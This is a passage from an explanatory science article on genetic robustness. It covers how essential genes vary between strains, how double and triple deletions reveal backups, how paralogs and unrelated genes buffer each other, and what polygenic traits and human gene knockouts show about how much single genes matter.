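| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.7% |

The pooled experiments of 2002 ran for 15 generations, by which time the mutant would hardly have declined. It would have almost disappeared after 5,000 generations, or a little over a year at one division every two hours.

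Chance also changes the numbers, especially in small populations. A common rule of thumb in population genetics is that selection outweighs chance if the disadvantage per generation is larger than about 1/*N*, where *N* is the effective number of individuals that reproduce. For a million yeast cells, the threshold is one part in a million, ten thousand times smaller than the 1 per cent that the growth measurement can detect. Natural selection can therefore act on disadvantages that are much too small to detect in the laboratory.

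### Essential in one strain, dispensable in another

The label "essential" is not permanent either. *Natural variants suppress mutations in hundreds of essential genes* reports that when geneticists repeated the yeast deletions in a close relative of the laboratory strain, more than 5 per cent of the essential genes differed between the two.

*The modifiers that cause changes in gene essentiality* (2026) extends the comparison to 18 natural strains. Van Schie and van Leeuwen (2026) explain the method in *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast*. The researchers deleted an essential gene from the laboratory strain but kept the cells alive with a spare copy on a removable ring of DNA. They crossed these cells with a natural strain, which produced offspring with many mixtures of the parents' genes, and selected for cells that had lost the ring. If any offspring grew, the natural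 strain had contributed something that made the gene dispensable.

Of about 800 essential genes, 39 (roughly 5 per cent) were dispensable in at least one natural genetic background. The difference was usually due to a single modifier gene. This was surprising because Pons and van Leeuwen had written in 2023 that such differences often came from complex combinations of variants.

Other experiments give different rates. *Transposon insertional mutagenesis of diverse yeast strains suggests coordinated gene essentiality polymorphisms* estimates that 3.5 per cent of the laboratory strain's essential genes are dispensable in at least one of 16 strains. It contrasts this with the 26 per cent found by Parts and colleagues, who used versions of genes that stop working at high temperature. Those versions may retain a little activity, which may be enough for some strains to survive. The lower figures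 are therefore more convincing as estimates for complete loss of a gene's function.

The transposon experiment found 567 genes that were essential in some of the 16 strains but not in others. The 3.5 per cent can account for only a small part of these, so most must be genes that the laboratory strain can survive without but at least one other strain can't.

Differences between strains can also be easy to overstate. Gąsienica and colleagues used RNA interference to weaken 294 genes in three strains of the worm *C. elegans* and judged the animals' health by how much of their bacterial food they ate. Of 101 genes that databases listed as essential, only 57 were essential in all three strains. But only 62 were essential in the standard strain, on which the databases rely, and just five of those were not essential in both of the other strains. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the change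 of method or criterion.

Human cancer cells vary more in which genes are essential. Pons and van Leeuwen cite an analysis of 324 cancer cell lines in which only about 40 per cent of essential genes were common to all the lines.

### Evolving around a missing gene

A cell line sometimes loses its need for an essential gene through a new mutation. Pons and van Leeuwen compiled 205 such genes in yeast, about 20 per cent of the essential genes tested. One of their sources, *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes*, covered 728 genes. For each gene, the experimenters searched for rare survivors among 100 to 150 million cells that lacked it.

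Almost every cell that lost one of these genes died, so the gene was critical to an individual cell. It was "dispensable" only in the sense that a large population had a good chance of containing a mutant that could live without it. In half of the cases with a known remedy, the only remedies were mutations that disabled another gene. Losing a second gene can therefore make the first loss survivable, whereas we would expect the opposite if each gene simply added its share to a common total.

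Bao and colleagues tried something similar in *S. sanguinis*, retesting 218 genes that earlier work had classed as essential. They handled the bacteria more gently, kept oxygen away and gave slow colonies up to six days to appear. They were able to delete 32 of the genes but still could not delete the other 186. Nine of the 32 mutants grew robustly, and four of those nine lacked genes that the bacterium was already known to need only when oxygen is present.

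The other 23 mutants grew very poorly. The researchers had to check the DNA of every apparent deletion, because some healthy-looking colonies had duplicated the target gene before losing one copy, and others had never lost it. They then transferred the 23 mutants, plus one that lacked a group of eight of the genes, to fresh medium six times. This produced 243 separately evolved populations.

In 241 of the 243, at least one new mutation appeared in more than half of the DNA readings. None of six populations of normal bacteria had a mutation that common, even after nine transfers. Many of the mutations were probably compensatory, though the team did not test all of them.

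The clearest case involved the eight genes that the researchers had removed together, which encode a pump that moves protons out of the cell. All 13 populations without the pump acquired mutations in one of two neighbouring genes for ion transport, and two of those populations also duplicated a region containing the genes for another proton pump. Such consistent changes are hard to explain by chance and suggest that the bacteria were evolving other ways to manage their ions.

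These experiments show that some essential functions have alternatives that a normal cell does not use, or does not use enough. However, the 23 bacterial mutants were already alive before evolution improved their growth. Their genes had counted as essential partly because the old test ended too soon. For 186 of the 218 genes, even the gentler method produced no living mutant.

### How rare is "rarely"?

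The phrase "rarely critical" is too strong for genes. Nearly one in five yeast genes is essential on rich medium, and about a third of gene knockouts in mice are lethal or reduce survival. In *M. genitalium*, most genes are essential.

Some essential genes are also counterexamples to Premise 2, like the enzymes of a pathway with no alternative route. In their 2010 paper, Hillenmeyer and colleagues classed a protein complex as essential if yeast needed more than 80 per cent of its members to grow on rich medium. By that standard, 68 of 312 complexes were essential. Each of these complexes depends on several proteins, yet losing almost any one of them is fatal. Similarly, deleting any one of the eight parts of the bacterial proton pump left the cells barely able to grow.

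Some genes are dispensable only because the cell is not using them, so their loss is not evidence of protection. Yeast growing on glucose can lose a gene for using galactose without harm, but the same deletion slows growth on galactose because nothing has taken over the gene's work. A count of harmless single deletions on rich medium includes both these unused genes and genes whose loss another part of the cell compensates for.

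## Deleting genes in pairs to find what covers for a missing gene

Deleting a second gene can help distinguish genes that a cell was not using from genes whose work something else took over. If gene B covers for gene A, a cell that loses both should do much worse than the separate losses would suggest. If the cell was not using A, losing A should do no more harm in a cell without B than in a normal one.

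### What to expect from two losses

To decide whether two losses together are worse than expected, geneticists need an expected value, and they usually get it by multiplying. Suppose that yeast without gene A grows to 90 per cent of the normal colony size, and yeast without gene B to 80 per cent. If the losses are independent, losing B should cost cells without A a fifth of their growth, just as it does normal cells. The double mutant should then have a fitness of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Geneticists call a departure from this value a genetic interaction and measure it by subtraction:

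ε = observed fitness of the double mutant − (fitness without A × fitness without B)

| Observed fitness | ε | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0 | no interaction |
| 0.40 | −0.32 | negative interaction |
| 0 | −0.72 | synthetic lethality |
| 0.80 | +0.08 | positive interaction |

Synthetic lethality is the extreme case of a negative interaction, in which losing both genes is fatal even though losing either one alone is survivable. A positive interaction can arise if gene A works only in a pathway that the loss of gene B has already stopped, so losing A does no further damage.

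The assumption that the effects of losing single genes multiply works fairly well. Esmaeili Anvar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening*, disabled several genes at once in human cells. They predicted the effect of losing two essential genes by adding the single effects on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying them. The predictions accounted for 78 to 91 per cent of the variation in the results.

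The test detects backups, but it would miss a function to which many genes each contribute a little. In the additive network of 100 parts described earlier, losing two parts leaves a performance of 0.98, while the expected value from multiplying the two single losses is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. The difference is 0.0001, and yeast geneticists commonly disregard interactions weaker than 0.08. If every gene contributed in this way, a map of the genome would show almost no interactions.

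### The yeast map

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) used automated crosses to make more than 23 million double mutants of baker's yeast, covering about 90 per cent of its genes. They could not delete essential genes, so they used versions of these genes that fail as the temperature rises, and grew the cells at temperatures that weakened them without killing them.

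The team found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. The average gene had about 100 negative interactions, or 2 per cent of the genes tested against it, and about 65 positive ones. Essential genes had roughly five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

Most of these interactions only slow growth. *Systematic analysis of complex genetic interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2018) reports that the map contains about 10,000 synthetic lethal pairs of nonessential genes. The 4,800 or so nonessential yeast genes can form about 11.6 million pairs, so fewer than one pair in a thousand is synthetic lethal, and losing a second nonessential gene at random is seldom fatal.

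The danger grows quickly with further losses, however, because the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of missing genes. Forty-one missing genes form 820 pairs. If synthetic lethal pairs were spread evenly over the nonessential genes, a cell that lost 41 of those genes at random, less than 1 per cent of them, would have about an even chance of losing both members of at least one such pair. This estimate is rough, because real interactions cluster on certain genes, which would raise the number of losses a cell could survive, while the accumulated effects of slow growth would lower it.

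Two genes can interact negatively even if neither backs up the other. Costanzo and colleagues found negative interactions in 63 per cent of gene pairs whose proteins belong to the same essential complex. A cell may cope with one weakened protein in a complex but not with two. Some interactions of essential genes therefore reflect a lack of spare capacity rather than the presence of a backup.

The map also suggests that yeast is more like a set of specialised modules than a system in which every gene contributes to everything. Genes that work in the same pathway or complex tend to interact with the same partners. When Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes by how similar their partners were, they found small clusters that matched complexes and pathways. These formed larger clusters that matched processes and compartments of the cell. Some genes did not fit neatly. For example, the genes for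 Hsp90, a protein that helps many others fold, interact with genes across many processes.

### A first map of a human cell

In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to HAP1, a line of human cells with only one copy of most genes. They made cell lines that each lacked one of 222 genes, then used CRISPR to knock out about 17,000 other genes in each line, one per cell. They compared the results with the same knockouts in ordinary HAP1 cells and found about 89,000 interactions among roughly 4 million gene pairs.

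That is about 2 per cent of the pairs tested. The test covered only about 2.5 per cent of all possible human gene pairs, according to the University of Bonn's *Understanding How Genes Interact* (2026), which quotes Maximilian Billmann as saying that researchers cannot simply measure the rest. They will have to predict which pairs are worth testing. Among gene pairs that have versions in both humans and yeast, those with a negative interaction in HAP1 cells were more likely than chance to have one in yeast too. Positive interactions did not show this pattern.

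A map of one cell line may also be a poor guide to another. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* (Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) compared eight cancer cell lines. Two related genes, *SOS1* and *SOS2*, relay growth signals and cover for each other only in cells that need them to do so. Losing both badly impaired lines that depended on a receptor called EGFR, but did no comparable harm in lines where a mutation in *KRAS* or *BRAF* already kept the growth signal switched on further along the pathway.

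### Duplicates or unrelated genes?

*SOS1* and *SOS2* are paralogs, genes in one genome that descend from a single duplicated gene. Paralogs are obvious candidates for backups because they start out as copies. In *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003) examined how paralogs affect the growth of yeast deletion strains. Yeast was significantly more likely to tolerate losing a gene with a paralog than a single-copy gene, especially when the two paralogs had similar sequences. Deleting the more active copy of a pair was more likely to do severe harm than deleting the less active one. The team estimated that paralogs cover for at least a quarter of the genes whose deletion has no visible effect.

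An earlier, more limited analysis attributed most of yeast's robustness to interactions among unrelated genes. Wagner later used large-scale deletion experiments to argue for distributed robustness, and the interaction maps seem to support him. *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2012) cites Stein and Aloy's count of 10,819 yeast gene pairs with a synthetic lethal or similarly harmful interaction. Only 2.5 per cent of these pairs were duplicates, while 35.7 per cent reflected redundancy between pathways.

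A quarter and 2.5 per cent are compatible because the first is a share of genes and the second is a share of pairs. Suppose yeast had 500 pairs of paralogs and every pair was synthetic lethal. Those pairs would provide backups for 1,000 genes, about a fifth of the nonessential ones, but would make up only 5 per cent of 10,000 synthetic lethal pairs. A gene usually has few close paralogs and may interact with a hundred unrelated genes, so counting pairs makes paralogs look unimportant even if they are very good backups.

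Gu and colleagues' estimate that paralogs cover for a quarter of the harmless deletions does not prove Wagner right either, because unrelated genes need not cover for the other three quarters. Some of those genes are idle on rich medium, and deleting others has effects too small to notice.

The same difficulty arises in worms. Conant's *Duplicate genes and robustness to transient gene knockouts in Caenorhabditis elegans* analysed an experiment that temporarily silenced more than 13,000 genes. Silencing had no detectable effect for 96 per cent of genes with duplicates and 88.7 per cent of those without. Genes with duplicates thus showed an effect about a third as often, but duplicates can't explain why nearly nine in ten single-copy genes also seemed dispensable.

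*Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* describes two studies in which mouse genes with paralogs were about as likely to be essential as genes without them. One proposed explanation is that the duplicated genes were unusually important to begin with, which might hide a real benefit from backups. One of the two studies found that their proteins have far more interaction partners than those of single-copy genes. Comparing duplicated genes with single-copy ones cannot rule out this kind of bias, but deleting both paralogs tests the backup directly.

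Unrelated genes can form synthetic lethal pairs. A well-known pair is *BRCA1* and *PARP1*, which are both involved in DNA repair. *BaCoN (Balanced Correlation Network) improves prediction of gene buffering* (Rohde, Demirtas and colleagues, 2025) notes that cells can survive losing either gene but not both. Doctors use this by giving drugs that inhibit PARP1 to patients whose tumours have *BRCA1* mutations.

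It is harder to show that one unrelated gene replaces another. Lin and colleagues found strong synthetic lethality between *OST4* and *ALG5*, which both help to attach sugar chains to new proteins. *ALG5* is needed to finish the chain, and *OST4* stabilises the complex that attaches it. Without one of them, the cell attaches fewer chains but probably still enough to survive. Losing both is fatal, probably because the two shortfalls combine, and this explanation doesn't require *OST4* to do the job of *ALG5*. The cell survives a single loss because it has spare capacity, which fits distributed robustness better than the idea of a backup part.

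### Most human paralogs do not cover for each other

Several teams have tested human paralogs by knocking out both members of a pair. Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues reanalysed five such studies with a single set of criteria and found 388 synthetic lethal pairs, only 26 of which appeared in more than one study. The overlap was small partly because the teams had tested surprisingly few of the same pairs, but results also varied between cell lines within a study. Esmaeili Anvar's team proposed 13 of the most consistent pairs as a reference set. In 12 of these, the two proteins were more than 70 per cent identical.

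Citing this work, Rohde and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of human paralogs do not buffer each other, although paralogs do so far more often than other gene pairs. Missed interactions are unlikely to change that conclusion. When Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues screened a melanoma cell line, their method detected 9 of the 12 reference pairs it tested. It would probably miss more of the weaker pairs, but it would have to miss most of them for buffering to be typical. A bigger limitation is that these experiments used cancer cells in dishes, so they would seem to miss buffering between paralogs that matter only in another tissue.

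Even genes that share an ancestor don't always cover for each other. In one line of leukaemia cells, none of the three *RAS* genes was essential on its own. Losing both *KRAS* and *NRAS* severely harmed the cells, but *HRAS* showed no interaction with either gene.

When a gene has a dedicated backup, the backup is often a paralog. Rohde and colleagues searched data from 1,019 cell lines for genes that become more important when another gene's activity is low. After correcting for misleading correlations, they found that 71 of their 100 strongest predictions, from about 147 million pairs considered, were pairs of paralogs. They assumed that only one or a few genes buffer any given gene, so their method favours dedicated backups over cover shared among many genes. With that qualification, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because paralogs supply many of the strongest individual backups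 but cannot account for most of the deletions that cells survive.

### Cover that is already there and cover that responds

A backup gene can work passively. If two paralogs are both expressed and either one alone makes enough protein for the cell, nothing needs to change when the other is lost. In active compensation, the cell responds to the loss, such as by making more of the remaining protein or using it in a new place.

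The related yeast proteins Hst1p and Sir2p are a clear example of the second kind of response. They normally keep different sets of genes switched off. In *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness*, Hickman and Rusche (2007) showed that when Hst1p is missing, Sir2p attaches to some of Hst1p's target genes and partly represses them, though it does not help repress them in a normal cell. In *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010) examined about 500 pairs of duplicate genes (paralogs) and concluded that paralogs must overlap in function to buffer each other. The two findings are compatible if the proteins overlap in what they can do, even if their normal jobs are separate.

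It is less clear how often cells make more of a paralog when its partner is lost. Peng and colleagues describe a proposal by Kafri and colleagues that such changes in gene activity are the main way one gene makes up for another. But *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) cites a later test of 202 yeast pairs in which just over 10 per cent showed this response. In those pairs, losing one gene increased the amount of protein made from the other only in conditions where the cell needed the missing function.

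Venkatesh and colleagues then looked for the same response in human HAP1 cells. They analysed knockouts of 34 genes and confirmed a drop in the corresponding protein for 23 of them. Of the 46 paralog pairs they could test, the remaining protein increased in 14 and decreased in 3. They had chosen genes likely to have backups, so 14 out of 46 probably overstates how common compensation is.

Their second analysis avoided this bias by using 930 tumours, many of which had lost one of their two copies of a gene. The team ran 5,128 tests of whether such a loss was associated with the level of a paralog's protein. The level was higher in 603 tests (12 per cent) and lower in 532 (10 per cent). The team calls the decreases "collateral loss". For example, tumours that had lost a copy of *GMPPB* had less of the related protein GMPPA. The two proteins join to form one working unit, so GMPPA may become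 unstable without GMPPB.

In this sample, losing a gene lowered a paralog's protein level almost as often as it raised it, and nearly four fifths of the tests showed no clear change. Losing one copy is a mild disruption, and complete loss might provoke a stronger response. But the increases seem related to survival. The odds of being synthetic lethal were about 2.5 times as high for compensating pairs as for other pairs, and the missing protein's partners tended to be more important for growth. The tumour data are correlational, so they cannot prove that the extra protein kept the cells alive.

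### When knockdowns are harsher than knockouts

Biologists discovered a different kind of active compensation because two ways of disabling a gene in zebrafish gave conflicting results. For years, they had knocked genes down by injecting embryos with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that bind to a gene's RNA and prevent it from producing protein. When gene editing made true mutants easy to obtain, many of them looked healthier than the injected fish, even though a knockout should leave no protein and a knockdown usually leaves some. In 2015, Kok and colleagues compared published morpholino results with a large collection of mutants. They could not find about 80 per cent of the defects reported in injected fish when they examined the corresponding mutants.

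One explanation is that morpholinos harm embryos in ways unrelated to the target gene. Rossi, Stainier and colleagues tested this in the same year with *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. Morpholinos against it caused severe vascular defects, but mutants had no obvious defects. They then injected the morpholino into the mutants. Side effects should have harmed the mutants as much as normal fish, but the mutants were less sensitive. Several related genes were also more active in the mutants, but not in the injected normal fish. Supplying the products of some of those genes to injected fish reduced their defects.

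Damaged RNA appears to trigger this response. Many mutations introduce a premature stop signal into a gene's RNA copies, and cells destroy such copies. In 2019, El-Brolosy, Stainier and colleagues found in zebrafish and mouse cells that related genes became more active only if the cell destroyed the RNA. Mutations that prevented the cell from making the RNA produced no such increase and caused more severe defects. This process, called transcriptional adaptation, does not depend on the cell detecting that a protein is missing. The genes that respond tend to have sequences similar to the destroyed RNA.

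Another group reported a similar mechanism in zebrafish at the same time, and researchers have since observed transcriptional adaptation in nematode worms and human cells. The effect is well supported, but much about it is still uncertain. The two groups emphasised different proteins in the machinery that destroys RNA, and nobody has shown that most mutations trigger the response. It also doesn't explain every discrepancy in zebrafish, because some morpholinos have toxic side effects.

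Transcriptional adaptation also cannot explain the robustness of the yeast deletion strains, which lack the whole gene and so make no damaged RNA from it that could be destroyed. The same applies to tumours that lost a whole copy of a gene. Transcriptional adaptation might have contributed to robustness in the HAP1 cells that Venkatesh and colleagues studied, because those knockouts were small insertions or deletions that left most of the gene in place. Two knockouts of the same gene can therefore differ in severity even if neither makes working protein.

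### Adding a third deletion

Deleting two genes will not reveal that they cover for each other if a third gene can also do their job. Yeast has three related genes, *CLN1*, *CLN2* and *CLN3*, whose proteins can each start a new round of cell division. It survives the loss of any two but not all three. Costanzo and colleagues similarly attribute the scarcity of interactions among certain transporter genes to extensive redundancy within their families.

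To look for three-way interactions, Kuzmin and colleagues took yeast strains with two genes deleted or weakened and crossed them with 1,182 strains that each had a third mutation. The expected fitness of a triple mutant must account for interactions between pairs. Suppose that losing any one of genes A, B and C leaves a fitness of 0.9, but losing both A and B leaves 0.60 instead of the 0.81 that multiplication predicts. If C interacts with neither A nor B, the triple mutant should have a fitness of 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. A measured fitness of 0.30 would indicate a three-way interaction of 0.30 − 0.54 = −0.24.

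Among about 196,000 triple mutants, the team found 3,196 negative three-way interactions. About two thirds of them modified an interaction between two of the genes, and the rest were connections the pairwise tests had missed. The team had mostly chosen genes without duplicates, so duplicates can explain few of these results. The results are better evidence that unrelated genes cover for each other than a large number of harmless single deletions would be, though some of the interactions may again come from shortfalls that combine.

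Three-way interactions tended to be weaker than pairwise ones, but Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that yeast has about 100 times as many of them. Because yeast has about 2,000 times as many possible triples of genes as pairs, a random triple would be about one-twentieth as likely to interact as a random pair.

The number of three-way interactions also depends on how researchers calculate them. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* reanalyses the yeast data using ratios throughout, where Kuzmin and colleagues had multiplied fitness values and then subtracted. The choice of method can change whether an interaction is positive or negative. Suppose that losing any one of three genes is harmless, but losing any two cuts fitness in half. Each pair then has an interaction of −0.5, and the subtraction method predicts a triple-mutant fitness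 of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. Fitness can't be below zero, so any triple mutant would seem to have a positive interaction. The ratio method predicts 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so a measured fitness of 0.05 would count as a negative interaction.

In human cells, a more basic obstacle is deleting all three genes in the same cell. Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues point out that if each knockout succeeds in 80 per cent of cells, only about half the cells lose all three genes. The others can keep growing, so a fatal combination can be missed.

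## Natural variation in people

Researchers cannot delete genes from people to see what happens, but mutations have already altered or disabled thousands of genes in different people. Geneticists can look for the effects in large collections of genomes and health records. Some studies compare people with slightly different versions of a gene, while others search for people with no working version. The two kinds of study can give very different impressions of how much a gene matters.

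### Twelve thousand variants for height

A polygenic trait is one whose variation comes from many genetic variants, most of small effect. Height is the best-studied example. Geneticists find the variants with a genome-wide association study, which examines a million or more places where people commonly differ by a single DNA letter. At each place, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given letter. The researchers fit a line relating height to the number of copies, and its slope estimates how much each copy adds to height.

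With over a million tests, the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce tens of thousands of false positives. Researchers therefore accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. The effects are also small. *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) puts the typical effect of the height variants that had passed this threshold at 1.43 millimetres. Adults of the same sex vary in height with a standard deviation of about 65 millimetres, so a study of 10,000 people can measure a variant's effect only to within about 0.9 millimetres, even if the variant is very common. A study of 5.4 million people reduces that uncertainty to about 0.04 millimetres.

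*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) found 12,111 independent variants in a sample of that size. These account for 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10 to 20 per cent in other populations. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) still used the 12,111 as its reference set and added 137 less common height variants, though it could not confirm all of them in a second group of people.

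A variant found this way identifies a region of the genome but not the gene responsible, because people tend to inherit nearby stretches of DNA together.

### The omnigenic model

Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height, and that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contain at least one. Many of the nearby genes have no obvious connection with growth. The researchers found a similar spread in schizophrenia, where genes active in most tissues contributed more in total to the inherited risk than genes active specifically in the brain.

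Their explanation, the omnigenic model, divides the genes active in a relevant tissue into two groups. A modest number are core genes, which affect the trait directly. The rest are peripheral and affect it only by changing how the core genes are regulated or how well they work. The model assumes that regulatory networks are so interconnected that any active gene is only a few steps from a core gene.

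Peripheral genes can together account for most of the variation in a trait because there are so many of them. Suppose a trait has 100 core genes and 10,000 peripheral genes, and variants of the core genes have five times the effect. A gene's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its effect, so each core gene contributes 25 times as much as a peripheral one. If each peripheral gene contributes one unit, the core genes contribute 2,500 units and the peripheral genes 10,000, or 80 per cent of the total. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) formalised this idea in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, with a model in which most inherited variation comes from variants that weakly alter the activity of distant genes.

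If the model is right, a variant that changes a gene's activity in some tissue will slightly affect every trait that depends on that tissue. This is close to distributed encoding, since each trait depends on many genes and each gene contributes to many traits. But the model still allows for some critical genes. Boyle and colleagues expect mutations that badly damage core genes to have the strongest effects on disease.

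*Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied* (2018) objects to the assumption that each disease has relatively few core genes, and argues that the search for them should not guide research. Boyle and colleagues had already acknowledged that some diseases may have no core genes. They also offered several definitions of a core gene, such as one with an understandable link to the disease or one whose loss has an especially strong effect. These definitions could apply to different genes.

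Later evidence suggests that the effects are widespread but less uniform than the strongest version of the model implies. In people of European ancestry, Yengo and colleagues traced nearly all the influence of common variants on height to 21 per cent of the genome. The variants tended to cluster near 462 genes whose mutations cause skeletal growth disorders. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* argues that regulatory networks have modules that limit how far a mutation's effects spread, much as the yeast interaction maps suggest.

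*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even the level of urate, a single chemical, is hugely polygenic. This suggests that diseases are not polygenic only because each of them combines many separate processes. Polygenic disease is consistent with robust systems that have multiple back-ups, as the 2018 critique says, but it is equally consistent with a system that has no back-ups and adds up many small contributions. Polygenic traits therefore support Premise 1, that each function depends on many parts, but they don't show what happens when a part is missing.

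### Small effects and important genes

Losing a gene can have a large effect even if the common variants near it change height by only a millimetre or so. Most variants behind polygenic traits lie outside the protein-coding sequence and probably alter how active a gene is, so the cell still makes the protein.

*MC4R*, for example, is the gene for a receptor in the brain that helps to restrain appetite. Hawkes and colleagues note that common variants some distance from the gene slightly raise body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), whereas variants that destroy its function cause severe obesity. Suppose that a common variant lowers the receptor's activity by 2 per cent and adds 0.2 to a person's body mass index. Even if the effect is proportional, losing all the activity would add 10, enough to take someone from a healthy 24 to an obese 34. An association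 study that measured only the common variant would find an effect of 0.2.

*FGF18* shows a similar contrast for height. The seven common variants whose nearest gene is *FGF18* change height by at most 0.26 centimetres. Hawkes and colleagues found rare variants in a regulatory stretch at the start of the gene with estimated effects of up to 6.7 centimetres. Some of these estimates rest on very few carriers, so the largest is probably too high, but it would have to be 25 times too high to match the common variants.

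Natural selection helps to explain why harmful variants with large effects are usually rare. Suppose that mutation disables one in every 100,000 copies of a gene per generation, and that people with one disabled copy have 10 per cent fewer children. The disabled copies become more common until selection removes them as fast as mutation creates them, which happens when

frequency × 0.10 = 1/100,000.

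The frequency is then one copy in 10,000. Each person has two copies of the gene, so about one person in 5,000 is a carrier. A study limited to variants with a frequency above 1 per cent would miss all of these disabled copies and detect only the milder variants that selection had allowed to spread.

Small effects from common variants can even be a clue that a gene is important. Hawkes and colleagues examined 75 rarer height variants that had some support in a second group of people. Of these, 64 lay within 35,000 letters of one of the 12,111 known variants, in regions that cover about a fifth of the genome. By chance, only about 16 would have been there.

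The size of a common variant's effect is nevertheless a poor measure of a gene's importance. In *Specificity, length, and luck*, Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2024) compared association studies of common variants with tests of rare damaging variants for 209 traits and found that the two methods systematically prioritise different genes. *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* suggests that genes whose activity can drive a trait are buffered against variants in the DNA around them and respond more to changes elsewhere in the network. An association study might therefore find little near such a gene, even if losing the gene would be disastrous.

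### People who lack a gene

The closest human equivalent of a knockout is a person whose two copies of a gene both carry mutations that should stop it from working. Such people are easier to find where many parents are related to each other. Suppose that one in 1,000 copies of a gene is broken. A child of unrelated parents has a one-in-a-million chance of inheriting two broken copies. A child of first cousins has a one-in-16 chance of inheriting the same ancestral copy from both parents, which raises the chance of having no working copy to about one in 16,000.

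*Exome sequencing and analysis of 44,028 British South Asians* (Kim, DeBoever and colleagues, 2026) studied adult volunteers of mainly Pakistani and Bangladeshi ancestry. Judging by their DNA, about a third had parents who were second cousins or closer. The team found 2,991 genes that at least one participant appeared to lack. UK Biobank, a health study with nearly ten times as many sequenced participants, had yielded 2,327 such genes.

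*A deep catalogue of protein-coding variation in 983,578 individuals* reports 4,848 such genes, more than a third of which were missing in only one person. Kim and colleagues report 7,348 across five datasets covering more than 1.4 million people, and say that 546 genes were missing only among the British South Asians. Depending on whether the total includes those 546, 37 to 39 per cent of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes have each been found missing in at least one person.

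Nearly everyone lacks some genes. Pfisterer and colleagues estimate that an average healthy person has 20 to 50 completely inactivated genes. Genes involved in smell and some genes for breaking down fats are over-represented among those that people can lack.

However, many of these knockouts are only predicted from DNA. In 21 people, both copies of the gene for p65, a protein that controls immune responses, contain a premature stop signal, but it is far enough along the gene that their cells might still make a shortened, partly working protein. Mutations in *GJB2* are a well-known cause of deafness, yet one survey found people with an apparent *GJB2* knockout and normal hearing. Six of the nine surveys that Pfisterer and colleagues list did not investigate the health of the people with knockouts.

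The total of 2,991 counts every gene equally, but where health records exist, the effects of losing a gene vary. Kim and colleagues found three women without a working copy of *HSD17B13*, a gene in a family involved in steroid metabolism, and all three had had successful pregnancies. But a participant with no working copy of *LPL*, which helps to clear fat from the blood, had about ten times the usual level of triglycerides, along with pancreatitis and type 2 diabetes.

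Drug trials provide indirect evidence that many of the losses are tolerable. Kim and colleagues found that, among 3,324 drugs that inhibit their targets, those whose target gene was missing in some people were 2.2 times as likely to get past the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This is only a correlation, but it would be hard to explain if the apparent knockouts were mostly sequencing errors or the people who had them were mostly ill.

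### Genes that nobody seems to lack

More than 60 per cent of human genes are absent from these lists. Some are presumably essential, and people who inherited no working copy died too young to be included in studies of adults. But a gene may also be absent because broken copies are rare.

UK Biobank shows how strong this second effect is. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* reports 10,071 genes with at least 100 carriers of one disabled copy, but only 1,202 with at least three people with two. This gap is not strong evidence that losing both copies is usually fatal, because people with two disabled copies would be rare even if the loss were harmless. If a gene has 100 carriers among 490,640 people, about one copy in 9,800 is disabled. The expected number of people with two disabled copies is then 490,640/9,800², or about 0.005, if parents are unrelated. Researchers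 would need about 200 biobanks of that size to expect one such person.

Among the genes their participants lacked, Kim and colleagues found fewer than expected that are essential in cultured cells, that mice die without, or that cause recessive diseases, which develop when both copies of a gene are faulty. The list of missing genes was still growing almost in proportion to the number of people sequenced, so many more will probably be found.

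Geneticists can get a clearer answer by studying people with one disabled copy of a gene, who are far more common than people with two. They use mutation rates to estimate how many different disabling variants of the gene should appear in a sample, then compare this with the number observed. If they expect 40 and find only 2, selection has probably removed most of the rest. For a short gene where they expect only 2, finding none is weak evidence of selection, because chance alone would produce that result about one time in seven.

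By such measures, according to Pfisterer and colleagues, about 15 per cent of human genes cannot tolerate the loss of one copy. "Cannot tolerate" overstates what the method detects. In the earlier example, where carriers had 10 per cent fewer children, selection would keep disabled copies scarce even if every carrier lived to old age. The 15 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many single losses kill, though it is a good estimate of how many genes affect reproduction when one copy is lost.

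### Harm that appears only with an infection

A person without a certain gene may look healthy only because they have not yet needed it. *IRF7* encodes a protein that helps to switch on the body's antiviral defences. Pfisterer and colleagues describe people without it as healthy but highly susceptible to life-threatening influenza. If doctors examined such a person before the infection, *IRF7* would seem dispensable, even though the person may need it to survive influenza.

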